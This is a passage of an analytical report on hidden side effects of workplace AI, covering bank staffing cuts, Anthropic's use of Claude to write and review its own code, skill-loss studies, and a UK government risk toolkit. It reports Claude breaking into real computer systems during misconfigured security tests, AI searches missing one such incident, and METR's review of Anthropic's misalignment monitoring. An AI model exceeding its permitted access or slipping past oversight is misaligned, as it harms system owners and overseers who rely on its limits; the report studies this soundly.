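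Commonwealth Bank's *Our Approach to Adopting AI* (2025), which appeared after the reversal, describes a fairly thorough process for AI systems. Developers test a model's accuracy, a colleague who did not build it reviews its data and performance, and an authorised person approves it. Periodic reviews follow once it is in use. Teams are also supposed to consider the potential impact on "our people" at the start, but when AI changes people's roles, the bank uses its ordinary consultation process, with support from human resources. The independent review, as described, would not include a forecast of how many calls people will still have to answer.

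A reviewer could check such a forecast against records most call centres already keep: total staff hours including overtime, the number of customers who contact the company again about the same problem, and demand compared with the same months of earlier years. Consulting staff would also help. The union, which wants workers to have a say at every phase of AI development, has an obvious interest in delaying job cuts, but its members had noticed that calls were rising.

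ITPro advises waiting a few months after introducing a bot before starting redundancies. For the bank, waiting three months would have meant paying 45 people for about 11 person-years of work. That is a real cost if the jobs turn out to be unnecessary, but calls were rising, so the bank would have had plenty for them to do.

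## AI developers that rely on their own models

Commonwealth Bank could have checked its bot against phone and overtime records, which the bot did not help produce. An AI developer that uses its own models for most of its work has fewer independent records, because the models also review the code and help investigate what went wrong. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is the main case here because it publishes the most about its own use of AI.

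### How much of the work Claude does

Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic was adding to its shared codebase in May 2026, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Before February 2025 the share was in the low single digits. Anthropic counts only the lines it can trace to Claude, which misses some of Claude's code. Other software also writes some of the remaining lines, so people probably write less than a fifth of the code.

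In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as many lines of code a day as in 2024. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because counting lines measures quantity and not quality. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that people produced about four times as much with AI, which the company suspects is also somewhat high.

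Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. The estimate is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Campbell (2026) reports the 26% figure in its headline, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*.

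Claude also judges whether Claude's coding sessions succeed. By that measure, its success rate on the most open-ended tasks rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76%. Anthropic checked a similar Claude judge for bias by having it compare Claude's proposed next step in a research session with the one the researcher had taken. The judge preferred the best model's proposal in 64% of 129 cases where the researcher had gone off course, but preferred the models' proposals in only about 20% of 127 cases where the researcher had chosen well. So the judge doesn't simply favour Claude, though it could still miss mistakes that Claude tends to make.

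### What staff reported in 2025

For *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025, interviewed 53 of them, and analysed 200,000 transcripts from its coding agent, Claude Code. Staff said they used Claude in 59% of their work, but more than half said they could "fully delegate" no more than a fifth of it and had to supervise the rest.

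In the transcripts, people seemed to step in less often over time. Between February and August 2025, the longest run of actions Claude took without human input rose from about 10 to 21 on average, and the number of human messages per session fell from 6.2 to 4.1. The tasks got harder over the same period.

Some interviewees worried about losing skills. One explained that an engineer who tracks down a difficult bug by hand learns how the system works by reading a lot of code that turns out to be irrelevant to the bug. Claude goes straight to the problem, so the engineer doesn't learn this. Supervising Claude takes the coding skills that people may lose by using it, which Anthropic calls a "paradox of supervision". Bainbridge made the same point about automation in 1983. One employee worried less about being unable to code alone than about being unable to use AI safely.

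Other staff did not think this mattered much. One admitted to losing skills but expected them to come back if needed. Another said that people who worry about this are assuming coding will someday go back to how it was. Programmers have given up low-level skills before, when newer languages began to manage a computer's memory for them. That is a good reason not to regret every lost skill. But Anthropic's engineers have to check Claude's work, which programmers rarely have to do with a language's memory management.

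Staff also asked each other fewer questions. One person said 80% to 90% of their questions now went to Claude, and a senior engineer was sad that junior colleagues came by less often, though the juniors got better answers and learned faster. About half of the staff reported no change in how their teams worked together. When a junior engineer asks a senior one for help, the senior engineer also learns what the junior is working on and has misunderstood, which doesn't happen when the junior asks Claude instead.

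The study shows what people at Anthropic felt was happening, but nobody tested whether their skills had declined. The answers weren't anonymous, and employees with strong views about Claude may have been more likely to take part. Claude now writes most of the code, so a repeat of the study might find more skill loss, or that people have adapted.

A wider survey of developers, *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), found a similar pattern. Respondents said that when using AI, they discussed problems with peers less and more often lost track of what their code was supposed to do. They reported almost no change in how much they found and fixed bugs. These findings are also self-reported.

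### A trial of learning with and without AI

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, directly tested AI's effect on learning. Shen did the research in a fellowship programme run by Anthropic, where Tamkin works, so the company had no obvious reason to want the result.

The participants were 52 programmers who used Python at least once a week but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at the same time. Half of them, chosen at random, had a chatbot that could see their code and write a full solution on request. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio and then took a quiz on it without AI.

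In Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026), the AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the control group 67%. The AI group finished about two minutes faster, but that difference could have been due to chance. The gap in scores was largest on questions about finding errors. Shen and Tamkin think this is because the control group ran into more errors while working and had to fix them alone.

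The researchers watched screen recordings of the AI group and sorted 24 people by how they had used the chatbot:

| Use of the chatbot | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Relied on it to fix or check code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
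| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The seven people who asked only about concepts scored about as well as the control group and were among the faster users. This suggests that programmers can use AI without learning less, but the groups were tiny, and people chose their own approach, so those who asked about concepts may already have been keener to learn Trio. Liu and colleagues' fraction experiment had the same self-selection problem when it compared people who asked for hints with people who asked for answers.

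Goedecke's *How does AI impact skill formation?* questions whether the trial proves that AI makes people slower and dumber, as some readers assumed. The trial doesn't show that AI made them slower, since everyone in the AI group finished the second task, while four of the 26 people in the control group ran out of time. A programmer who needs Trio only once may also be right not to learn it. The low score becomes a problem if that person later has to approve AI-written Trio code.

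The trial measured how people failed to learn a new skill, which is different from losing an old one, as the Polish endoscopists may have done. It also tested people within minutes of the task, so it can't show what they would have known a month later. Anthropic describes the participants as mostly junior, but more than half had been coding for at least seven years, and the AI group scored lower at every level of experience. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o, which is now an old model. Anthropic expects coding agents to have a larger effect because they leave the user even less to do.

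### Whether people understand code they had AI write

In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a small web game. Some used an agent that edited the code directly, and others used a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets, so those students had to write most of the code themselves.

The students who used the agent built a more accurate game in less time but did much worse on questions about their own code. When the students then had to add features without the agent, those who had used it did only slightly better, despite starting from better code, and they did worse once the researchers accounted for how good the first version was. Among agent users, beginners submitted code as accurate as that of experienced students but understood it less. A manager who looks only at the finished code therefore can't tell who could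 fix it.

Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, came closer to measuring oversight. Their 35 participants, a mix of students, academics and professional developers, wrote one short program by hand and another with a chatbot. The researchers then planted faults in both programs and asked the participants to find them. On average, they found 11% more faults in the code they had written by hand and worked 20% faster. The programs were very short and the chatbot was a fairly small model, so the gap could be quite different at a company like Anthropic.

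Code reviewers have always read code that somebody else wrote, but when AI writes the code, the person submitting it may not understand it well either. If a reviewer asks a colleague why a line is there, the colleague may now ask Claude and pass on the answer.

### When the model helps check itself

Much of Anthropic's checking now involves Claude. An automated Claude reviewer reads proposed changes to the company's code before they are merged. Claude has also searched records of its own past behaviour for security incidents. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that the risk of catastrophic harm from the company's models is low. One section of the report is Claude's review of the assessment of misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend).

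AI developers' reliance on their own models is documented, but the harm people fear from it is still mostly theoretical. Another copy of a model, or a successor trained in a similar way, may well share its blind spots. Engineers who are out of practice, or who never learned the system, are less likely to notice what both models missed.

An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose that AI-written code contains 100 faults, and that an AI reviewer and a human reviewer each catch 60% of the faults they see:

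faults that get through = faults × (1 − share the AI catches) × (1 − share the person catches) = 100 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 16

If the AI reviewer catches only 30% of the faults in code written by a similar model, because the two models tend to make the same mistakes, the number of faults that get through rises to 28. If the human reviewer also catches only 30%, the number rises to 49. The AI reviewer would still score 60% in an accuracy validation that used faults from human-written code.

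Nobody outside Anthropic knows the real values, and a shared blind spot might be small. However, models have been found to favour résumés they wrote themselves, which suggests that they do not always treat their own output neutrally. None of Anthropic's reports discussed here describes a serious flaw that was missed because two models shared a blind spot.

In one documented case, an AI search missed something important. In July 2026 Anthropic looked for occasions when Claude had broken into real computer systems during security tests. The tests were supposed to be simulations, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says the company relied on AI agents for the search because it had many transcripts and wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. The search found three incidents but missed a set of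 transcripts that contained a fourth. Anthropic came across that set in August while preparing material to share with METR.

The agents never found the set of transcripts, a mistake a hurried person could also have made, so the miss doesn't show that Claude overlooked its own misconduct. But the set turned up because an outside organisation was going to look at the material.

### The case for AI review

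AI reviewers also find faults that people miss. Anthropic ran its Claude reviewer over past changes that skilled engineers had made to its code. It found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind incidents on claude.ai, the website where people use Claude.

This is good evidence that AI review helps, but Anthropic doesn't report how many false alarms the reviewer raised, and engineers who get too many may start ignoring its warnings. The company also describes these bugs as mistakes its engineers had missed in their own code, so the result is weaker evidence of how well Claude catches faults in code that Claude wrote.

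The amount of code also matters. If the fault rate per line stays the same, a reviewer that catches a third of the faults offsets a 50% increase in code, since 1.5 × (1 − 1/3) = 1. To offset eight times as much code, it would have to catch 87.5%. Eight times as many lines probably doesn't mean eight times as many chances for failure, and Claude's code may have fewer faults per line than people's did, though many Anthropic staff think it was worse than human-written code in late 2025 and about equal by mid-2026. Human review has become a bottleneck at the company, as it may have at Amazon.

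Some checks are too large for people to do. After it found the fourth incident, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. A person reading one a minute would need more than 80 years of full-time work to read the flagged transcripts. The wider search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. Finding the known incidents was a useful test, but the search could still have missed other kinds of incident.

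### Judging safety research

Claude can also do safety research, at least when somebody else has defined what counts as success. In an experiment that Anthropic published in April 2026, Claude agents worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score measured how far they closed the gap between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 combined hours, at a computing cost of about $18,000. The method didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models, and people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules.

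Deciding which research is worth doing is harder for the models. In mid-2026 Anthropic still saw a large gap between Claude and people in choosing goals, and thought people were better, for now, at picking important problems, deciding whether to believe a result and knowing when to give up on an approach. The gap may close, since the figure in the next-step comparison rose from 51% to 64% in five months. But the researchers had picked the cases in that comparison because a person had chosen badly, so the result is weak evidence that a model can recognise good research in general.

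If AI can produce far more safety research than before but can't reliably tell which of it is good, the developer will need more expert judgement from people. Those experts learned largely by doing the kind of work that Claude now does for them. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 coding sessions and found that Claude did more work per instruction for people who knew more about the subject. Expertise is therefore still useful, which gives people some reason to acquire it but doesn't give them practice at the work.

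### What METR could confirm from outside

METR reviewed the misalignment section of the August risk report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low. But they based this mainly on the models not yet being capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less on Anthropic's safeguards or its efforts to train the models to behave well.

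They called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

If the risk is low mainly because the models have limited capabilities, that reassurance will weaken as the models improve, and Anthropic is using them to speed up that improvement. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

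METR's reviews also have limits. Jurkovic and colleagues describe theirs as relatively lightweight. They worked only from the internal version of the risk report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing and METR changed none of its conclusions. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR much deeper access but then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, but readers cannot check much of the reasoning behind them.

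Anthropic plans to place evaluators from several independent organisations inside the company, with access similar to that of its own risk teams. They could measure how many faults Anthropic's reviewers catch, which none of these reports gives. As in Oertel and colleagues' experiment, they could plant harmless faults in proposed changes and count how many the engineers and the Claude reviewer each find, with separate counts for code written by people and by Claude. Repeating the test every few months would show whether the engineers were getting worse at finding faults, and whether they and Claude were missing the same ones.

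## The UK government's Assist: looking for unintended consequences in advance

In most of the cases so far, people started looking for side effects after something had gone wrong. The developers of Assist, a writing tool for the UK government's press officers and campaign staff, tried to list its side effects while they were still introducing it. There seem to be no public reports of serious harm from Assist, so the question is whether looking ahead helped.

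A team in the Cabinet Office, the department that coordinates the government's work, built the first prototype of Assist in six weeks and began testing it with users in late 2023, according to Government Communications' *Supporting communicators with generative AI*. Staff use Assist to brainstorm, summarise documents and draft communications plans, and it has more than 50 ready-made prompts for common tasks. According to the Cabinet Office's official record of the tool, in October 2025 it ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and about 6,500 people had access.

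Assist did well in the standard checks. The Cabinet Office completed a data protection impact assessment in June 2024. *Government Communications Service Assist (formerly called GCS Co-Pilot)* records that in April 2025 assessors rated the tool green on all 14 points of the government's standard for digital services. The points include privacy, reliability and ease of use, but none covers the tool's effect on users' skills or workload. The assessors suggested a long-term content designer, who could judge the quality of what Assist writes, but this advice was optional.

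### Why the team wanted another kind of check

Two of the team's behavioural scientists, Holly Marquez and Moira Nicolson, explain their approach in the Cabinet Office's *The Mitigating ‘Hidden’ AI Risks Toolkit* (2025). They define "hidden" risks as unintended consequences that people tend to overlook until they become obvious problems.

They describe three common approaches to AI safety. Developers can make the tool itself safer, for example with better training data. An organisation can put a human in the loop, or make users responsible for checking the output, usually through terms and conditions. Marquez and Nicolson consider all three useful but insufficient. Better training data will not help an exhausted employee, and a reviewer may lack the time, knowledge or confidence to disagree with the tool. Few people read terms and conditions, which the toolkit compares to the "may contain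 nuts" warnings that people with allergies often miss.

Organisations had little experience of these tools, so the team used thought experiments. In one, Marco's employer automates all his easy tasks so that he can concentrate on difficult ones. The easy tasks had given him a rest, and without them he becomes tired and less productive. In another, Robert, a manager who has to save money, cuts staff because he assumes AI assistants will make up for the loss. The remaining staff are overstretched and afraid to tell him. In a third, Sarah has to check an AI tool's scores for job applicants. The scores look plausible, and she assumes her employer would not have provided an unreliable tool, so she changes nothing and any bias in the scores goes uncorrected.

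Robert's mistake resembles the one Commonwealth Bank made a few weeks after the toolkit came out, and Sarah behaves much like the participants in the University of Washington's hiring experiment. Marco's case is a looser match for the US technology company, where people became busier by taking on extra work. These parallels make the thought experiments more believable, but any long list of possible problems will include some that actually happen.

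The team sorted the risks into six categories:

| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Quality assurance | An employee in a hurry copies inaccurate AI text into a briefing, and others cite it |
| Task-tool mismatch | A senior manager asks staff to use the tool for something it does badly, and nobody objects |
| Perceptions, emotions and signalling | Staff take the rollout as a sign that speed matters more than quality |
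| Workflow and organisational challenges | Staff lose skills they would need if the tool became unavailable |
| Ethics | A biased tool makes unfair decisions more frequent |
| Human connection and technological overreliance | A chatbot replaces a call centre, and vulnerable callers cannot reach a person |

The categories overlap. For example, Robert's staff cuts could go under the first, fourth or sixth. This hardly matters for a checklist meant to prompt ideas, but it means we can learn little from the number of risks in each category.

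### From users' prompts to 33 risks

The team first read a random, anonymised sample of early prompts, and surveyed and interviewed users. Many were using Assist to summarise documents or draft communications plans. For each use, the team asked how it could backfire, including what might happen if many people in an organisation did the same thing.

This produced more than 100 hypothetical risks, or "over 90" according to a companion guide, the Cabinet Office's *The People Factor* (2025). In workshops, the team ranked the risks by likelihood and severity and narrowed them to 33 priorities. Each category had an owner. An AI engineer and a behavioural scientist shared quality assurance. The team tracked some risks with data it already had, such as login rates, and added survey questions for others. It responded with measures including compulsory training, sessions for senior managers and ready-made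 prompts.

The team meets for 45 minutes every fortnight to discuss the risks. Going through all 33 would leave less than a minute and a half for each, so owners report what they have noticed. Over time the team has dropped some risks that did not seem to materialise and added new ones. A problem could still go undiscussed if nobody notices it and no data track it.

Reading real prompts is a good way to find uses that managers never planned. A similar exercise at West Midlands Police might have shown that staff were using Copilot to research old football matches. But prompts don't show what people do with the answers. Even a complete set would not show whether a communicator checked a summary before sending it to a minister, or which colleague they would have asked if Assist had not existed.

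### Three conditions for human oversight

The team concluded that human oversight works only if reviewers have relevant expertise, enough time, and the authority to challenge both the output and the way people use the tool. The Assist team can improve expertise through training, but time and authority depend mostly on managers in about 200 organisations, who may want staff to use any time saved for other work.

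Assist's terms of service make users responsible for what they do with its output, one of the safeguards that Marquez and Nicolson consider too weak by itself. The Cabinet Office combines it with compulsory training on how to check outputs, which is consistent with their advice, but neither measure gives users more time to check.

Research that the toolkit cites on American bail judges suggests that expertise and authority may not be enough either. According to the toolkit, 90% of the judges' overrides of an algorithm introduced more bias. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) instead found that 90% of the judges were less accurate than the algorithm when they overrode it.

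The study covered 37,855 cases and 62 judges in a large city in the mid-Atlantic US between 2016 and 2020. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of misconduct, which meant missing a court date or being arrested again before the case ended, and recommended release or detention. Judges overrode the recommendation in 18% of cases. For each judge, the researchers calculated:

effect of discretion = misconduct rate among the people the judge released − misconduct rate if the algorithm had released the same share

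If a judge released 80 of 100 defendants, the researchers compared those decisions with releasing the 80 who had the lowest risk scores. Otherwise a lenient judge could look inaccurate simply for releasing more people. Nobody can observe what detained defendants would have done if released, so the researchers had to estimate it. Cases reached judges more or less at random, so the researchers could extrapolate from judges who released nearly everyone with similar scores. Other estimation methods gave similar results.

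On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, about 15% of the average rate. Nearly 70% of judges would have done better by making their overrides at random. But 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness, apparently because they made better use of information it did not have. In a survey, the less accurate judges said they gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. This is the closest support for the toolkit's wording, but it does not show that 90% of overrides added bias.

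The corrected finding still supports the argument that human oversight can fail, but it complicates the three conditions. The judges had full authority to disagree, and those who did well had similar years of experience to those who did badly. Time may have been short, since they usually decided from a written report before a hearing of less than five minutes. Sarah never disagreed with the tool, whereas most of these judges disagreed with it and were wrong. Encouraging reviewers to challenge AI more often would help in her case but could make decisions worse in theirs. An organisation can tell which problem it has only by comparing outcomes with and without the reviewers' changes.

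The toolkit also says that 60–80% of aviation accidents come from "smaller, less visible problems", such as poor maintenance and miscommunication, and suggests that AI risks will probably follow a similar pattern. It cites two sources for the figure, a 2006 study of commercial aviation by Scott Shappell and colleagues and a 2015 paper about errors in radiology. But the statistic usually refers to accidents in which human error played a part, a different category that would include a pilot's mistake during a storm. Shappell and colleagues attributed most causes to the crew or the environment and far fewer to supervision or the organisation, so their study is weak support for the toolkit's emphasis on organisational habits. Even a correct figure for aviation would not show how much of the harm from AI has mundane causes.

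### What the adoption figures show

The published results mostly concern how many people use Assist. By July 2026, more than 90% of the profession used it, according to the OECD's page *Government Communication Service Assist* (2026). Over 30% of users logged in each week. The average user reportedly saved about three hours a week, and the projected saving was £5.5 million a year.

These numbers are hard to reconcile. If 90% of 6,500 people each saved three hours a week for 44 working weeks, they would save about 770,000 hours, and £5.5 million would work out at about £7 an hour, well below the minimum wage. If only the 30% of them who log in weekly saved that much, the figure would be about £24 an hour, which is more plausible, so the three hours may apply to regular users. According to the Cabinet Office's companion guide, the team used users' estimates but also compared how long tasks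 took with and without Assist.

The guide also reports that the team "de-risked" more than 50 uses of Assist, meaning that the team put safeguards in place. It gives no count of errors or other harm before and after. The guide also credits a reworded reminder with a 180% rise in completion of the compulsory training. That figure compares the week before the reminder with the week after, a method the guide calls "crude". Higher completion may well be useful, but it does not show that people checked their drafts more carefully.

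No published evaluation seems to have tested whether the toolkit prevented harm. One way to test this would be to introduce its safeguards in some teams earlier than in others, then have independent editors count the errors in a sample of each team's finished documents. The Assist team could also publish how many of its 33 priority risks materialised and which problems nobody had predicted. This should take fairly little extra work, because the team already reviews its predictions. Other parts of government are recommending the approach. The official guidance page *AI governance* tells project teams to consult the Cabinet Office's work on hidden risks.

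A longer list of risks would not settle the matter. *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (2026) classifies 8,356 scenarios in which AI agents cause problems at work, and rates 79% of those about eroded abilities as "limited" in severity. In a usability study, 26 workers found its categories clearer than two alternatives, which is evidence that people can use them to sort risks. But the 79% is a share of scenarios and does not show how often such harm happens.

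### Whether "none" is too strong

Marquez and Nicolson write that "none" of the current, mostly technical approaches to AI safety are equipped to handle hidden risks, though they concede that red teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail, might help. The announcement for their November 2025 seminar on the work still said that conventional risk assessment would miss some wider harms until they had happened (BR-UK's *Surfacing and Mitigating the “Hidden Risks” of AI*).

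The claim is convincing in Marco's case, since no change to a model's training data would give him back his easy tasks. It is less convincing in Sarah's, because less biased scores would lead to less discrimination even if she checked none of them. The Assist team also uses technical measures against hidden risks. Its ready-made prompts make a poor result less likely, and its software classifies users' messages to detect misuse.

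"None" is also too strong if it includes approaches that are not mainly technical. The ICO and NIST had already warned about changes in people's behaviour, and the EU's AI Act names automation bias. Under the government's own *Guidance on the impact evaluation of AI interventions*, which the companion guide recommends, evaluators should be clear about "risks and potential unintended consequences". A fairer claim is that existing approaches often mention these risks but don't give project teams a practical way to find them. The toolkit offers one, and its list of questions is probably more useful to a busy team than a general instruction to consider side effects.

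### The government's later risk toolkit

In September 2026 the government published a broader *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026) for teams that build, buy or use AI. It has nine risk categories, including security, fairness and legal compliance, and does not use the six from the earlier toolkit. Its list of possible impacts includes some of the same concerns, such as staff stress, lower morale and the loss of human skills. It includes a question about whether a human in the loop has enough expertise and information, but not about whether that person has enough time.

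Some of the toolkit's suggested treatments use the approach that Marquez and Nicolson criticised. One is to tell users that they rely on the output "at their own risk" and must verify it. Another is a policy that users should check AI-generated content for accuracy. The toolkit classes both as "transference", or shifting responsibility for a risk to somebody else. It also recommends training and continued monitoring, so a team that followed all of its advice would not depend on a disclaimer.

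Teams score each risk from 1 to 5 for likelihood and for impact, then multiply the two. This can hide losses that are small for each organisation but large in total. Suppose 6,500 users each spend ten minutes a week correcting colleagues' AI drafts. Over 44 weeks, at £20 an hour, that costs about £950,000, which is a "major" impact, or 4, on the toolkit's scale. Divided among 200 organisations, it is under £5,000 each, which is "negligible", or 1. If the loss is almost certain, each organisation scores it 5 out of 25, while the government as a whole should score it 20.

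The toolkit encourages departments to share their risk logs with a central team, which could add up such losses. The team also plans to use the logs to decide where causal mapping would help most. Causal mapping means tracing the decisions and events that lead to a harm, so that an organisation can intervene earlier. The guidance describes this work but does not include a map.

The 2025 toolkit does include a simple one, for Sarah. Her employer buys the scoring tool and makes the training optional, she trusts the scores, and she does not ask a second person to check them. Each step has a possible remedy, such as compulsory training or a second assessor. But because Sarah is imaginary, a remedy that sounds right for her could fail in a real office. For example, a second assessor who sees the AI's scores may trust them as much as she does.

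## What the cases share, where they differ, and why the checks missed them

The table compares the nine cases. Its last column rates the evidence that AI caused the change, which is often weaker than the evidence that the change happened.

| Case | What people checked | What changed | Who bore the cost | What revealed it | Evidence that AI was the cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopy | Detection with the tool on and off, in trials | Doctors found fewer adenomas without the tool | Possibly patients | A trial that kept switching the tool off | Weak to moderate: one before-and-after comparison, at odds with later studies |
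| West Midlands Police | The report, but not where its claims came from | Colleagues passed on an answer from Copilot without knowing its source | Mainly the force's credibility | Journalists, MPs and inspectors | Strong for the false match, weak for the ban |
| AI scribes | Accuracy of notes and codes | Fuller notes supported higher charges | Insurers, then patients and employers | Insurers' claims data | Moderate for a small rise at one health system, weak for the insurers' billions |
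| Hiring | Selection rates by group | Recruiters followed biased scores, and tailored letters became less informative | Applicants | Experiments and platform data | Strong within the experiment, moderate for letters |
| Amazon | Code changes, through human review | An agent acted with an engineer's permissions, and staff inflated their AI use | Amazon and its customers | Leaks to journalists | Disputed for the outages, fairly good for the inflated use |
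| US technology company | Not reported | Staff took on more work and worked through breaks | Staff | Researchers who spent eight months there | Weak: one company, no comparison group |
| Customer service | How many contacts the bot handled | Managers cut jobs or stopped hiring | Staff, probably customers | A union at the bank, the chief executive at Klarna | Strong that the bank misjudged its staffing, weak for Klarna's drop in quality |
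| AI developers | Model behaviour, and code | Engineers delegated more and asked colleagues less | No documented victims so far | Staff surveys and experiments | Good for weaker learning, none for serious harm |
| Assist | Privacy and service standards | Its method looks for lost skills, rushed checking and staff cuts based on assumed savings, among other risks | Civil servants and the public, if the risks materialise | Users' prompts, surveys and fortnightly reviews | No reported harm to explain |

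Standard checks did not reveal the problem in any of these cases, which is not very surprising, because a case in which a check had worked would probably not have been included. Several of those who did notice had a stake in finding fault, such as the union that wanted to save jobs and the insurers that wanted to pay less. Their figures therefore need careful checking, but their involvement also suggests that similar problems go unnoticed where nobody has such a stake.

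The cases differ most in why people changed their behaviour. Clinics billed at higher levels, applicants had chatbots tailor their letters and Amazon staff used extra tokens because they gained by it, or thought they would. The recruiters in the experiment probably didn't notice how much they were following the AI, and the same may be true of the Polish doctors. Training might help a recruiter who hasn't noticed, but it will do little about a clinic that earns more from fuller notes. Somebody would have to change the prices to address that.

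### Why the checks missed them

Standard checks cover the tool, but in most of these cases the trouble was in the work around it, such as the staffing forecast at Commonwealth Bank. *CIRCLE* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI in everyday use, separates a tool's immediate outputs from its later effects on workflow, people's skills and who makes decisions, and eventually on productivity and profit. *Making AI Evaluation Deployment Relevant Through Context Specification* (2026) argues that managers have little evidence of whether a tool creates value or only moves the burden to another part of the workflow, as workslop does.

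*Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) shows how an overall figure can hide disparities. It reports an audit of a Barcelona city agency that matches jobseekers with employers. The agency's analysts search for candidates on TalentClue, a commercial platform, then shortlist them by hand. Across about 497,000 candidate-vacancy pairings from 2017 to 2022, any overall difference between men and women was too small to distinguish from chance. But for mid-salary jobs the impact ratio for women was 0.79, just under the usual warning threshold of 0.8. The records also contained nobody aged 55 or over, although that age group made up 15.6% of the city's workforce. An impact ratio cannot reveal that kind of exclusion because it compares only people in the data.

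The audit shows that gaps existed better than it explains them. Nearly a quarter of the records gave no gender, and none gave qualifications or experience, so some of the differences may reflect who applied for which jobs. The vendor did not disclose how TalentClue ranks candidates, and the analysts kept no record of their search terms. Galdón-Clavell's organisation, Eticas, carries out audits like this one, so it would benefit if more employers thought they needed them.

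Most checks also happen before people have formed habits around the tool. The drop in Poland appeared within about three months, and Klarna took 15 months to admit lower quality. In Barcelona, the gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates shrank from 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, so an auditor's finding would have depended on the year. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) conclude in the NIST report *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* that tests in controlled settings cannot account for how people use a system in practice. They drew on 87 papers and on workshops with federal staff and about 200 outside experts. Participants thought researchers had paid too little attention to how people and AI systems change each other's behaviour over time.

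Repeating a check later does not help if it measures the same thing, as with the second accuracy validation of the invented drafting tool.

Organisations mostly check for harm to themselves and to the people they deal with directly. A clinic does not see its patients' insurance premiums, and an employer does not see the nine other companies that rejected the same applicant. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) points out that when several organisations supply and use the parts of an AI system, none of them has full knowledge or control of it. A developer cannot see the workplaces where its tool is used. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) notes that companies need to evaluate tools where they use them but rarely have the necessary information from the developer.

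Finally, human oversight depends on reviewers behaving as the policy describes. In the hiring experiment they mostly followed even severely biased recommendations, and some of WhatsApp's engineers approved AI-written changes too readily. Most of the American bail judges, by contrast, made results worse by overriding the algorithm. Even a diligent reviewer usually sees one case at a time, so *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) proposes a separate job of looking across many cases. In its example of AI that reads head scans, the person doing this job would look for repeated errors in particular groups of patients and for staff time lost to false alarms.

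### What safety engineers would add

Safety engineers have long argued that a system can fail even when all of its parts work. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to AI, using disasters such as Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. (AUC, or area under the curve, is a common measure of a model's performance.) In another of their examples, the 737 MAX, Boeing told regulators that a new subsystem was safe because it had worked well in a military tanker, but the airliner's version differed in important ways that pilots didn't know about. An organisation that buys an AI tool because it did well elsewhere relies on a similar argument.

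If the press account is right, Amazon's December incident fits this view, because a reviewer who assessed the engineer's role and the agent separately might have approved both.

Kroll and colleagues also warn that a human in the loop can become a "moral crumple zone", Madeleine Clare Elish's term for a person who takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent. When an Uber test car killed a person in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors charged the safety driver, although the car's software had also failed to recognise the victim. Assist's terms of service create a milder version of this risk by making users responsible for the output.

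Kroll and colleagues start from disasters and look back for causes, which weakens their argument. Rushed staff, ignored warnings and meaningless paperwork are also common in organisations that never have a disaster, so their presence does not predict one. Mistakes at a nuclear reactor are also far harder to undo than mistakes in an office, where somebody can usually correct a bad document the next day.

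They also reject the idea that AI itself could cause a catastrophe, but this doesn't follow from their main point. Safe parts can combine into an unsafe system, but that doesn't rule out a part being dangerous by itself. When Claude broke into real computer systems during security tests, both the setup mistake and the model's behaviour mattered.

In aviation and nuclear power, engineers routinely assess whether a system stays safe when a person makes a mistake or one part fails. AI audits that assess an organisation in this way, and not just its models, are still uncommon.

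### Failures that a standard check could have caught

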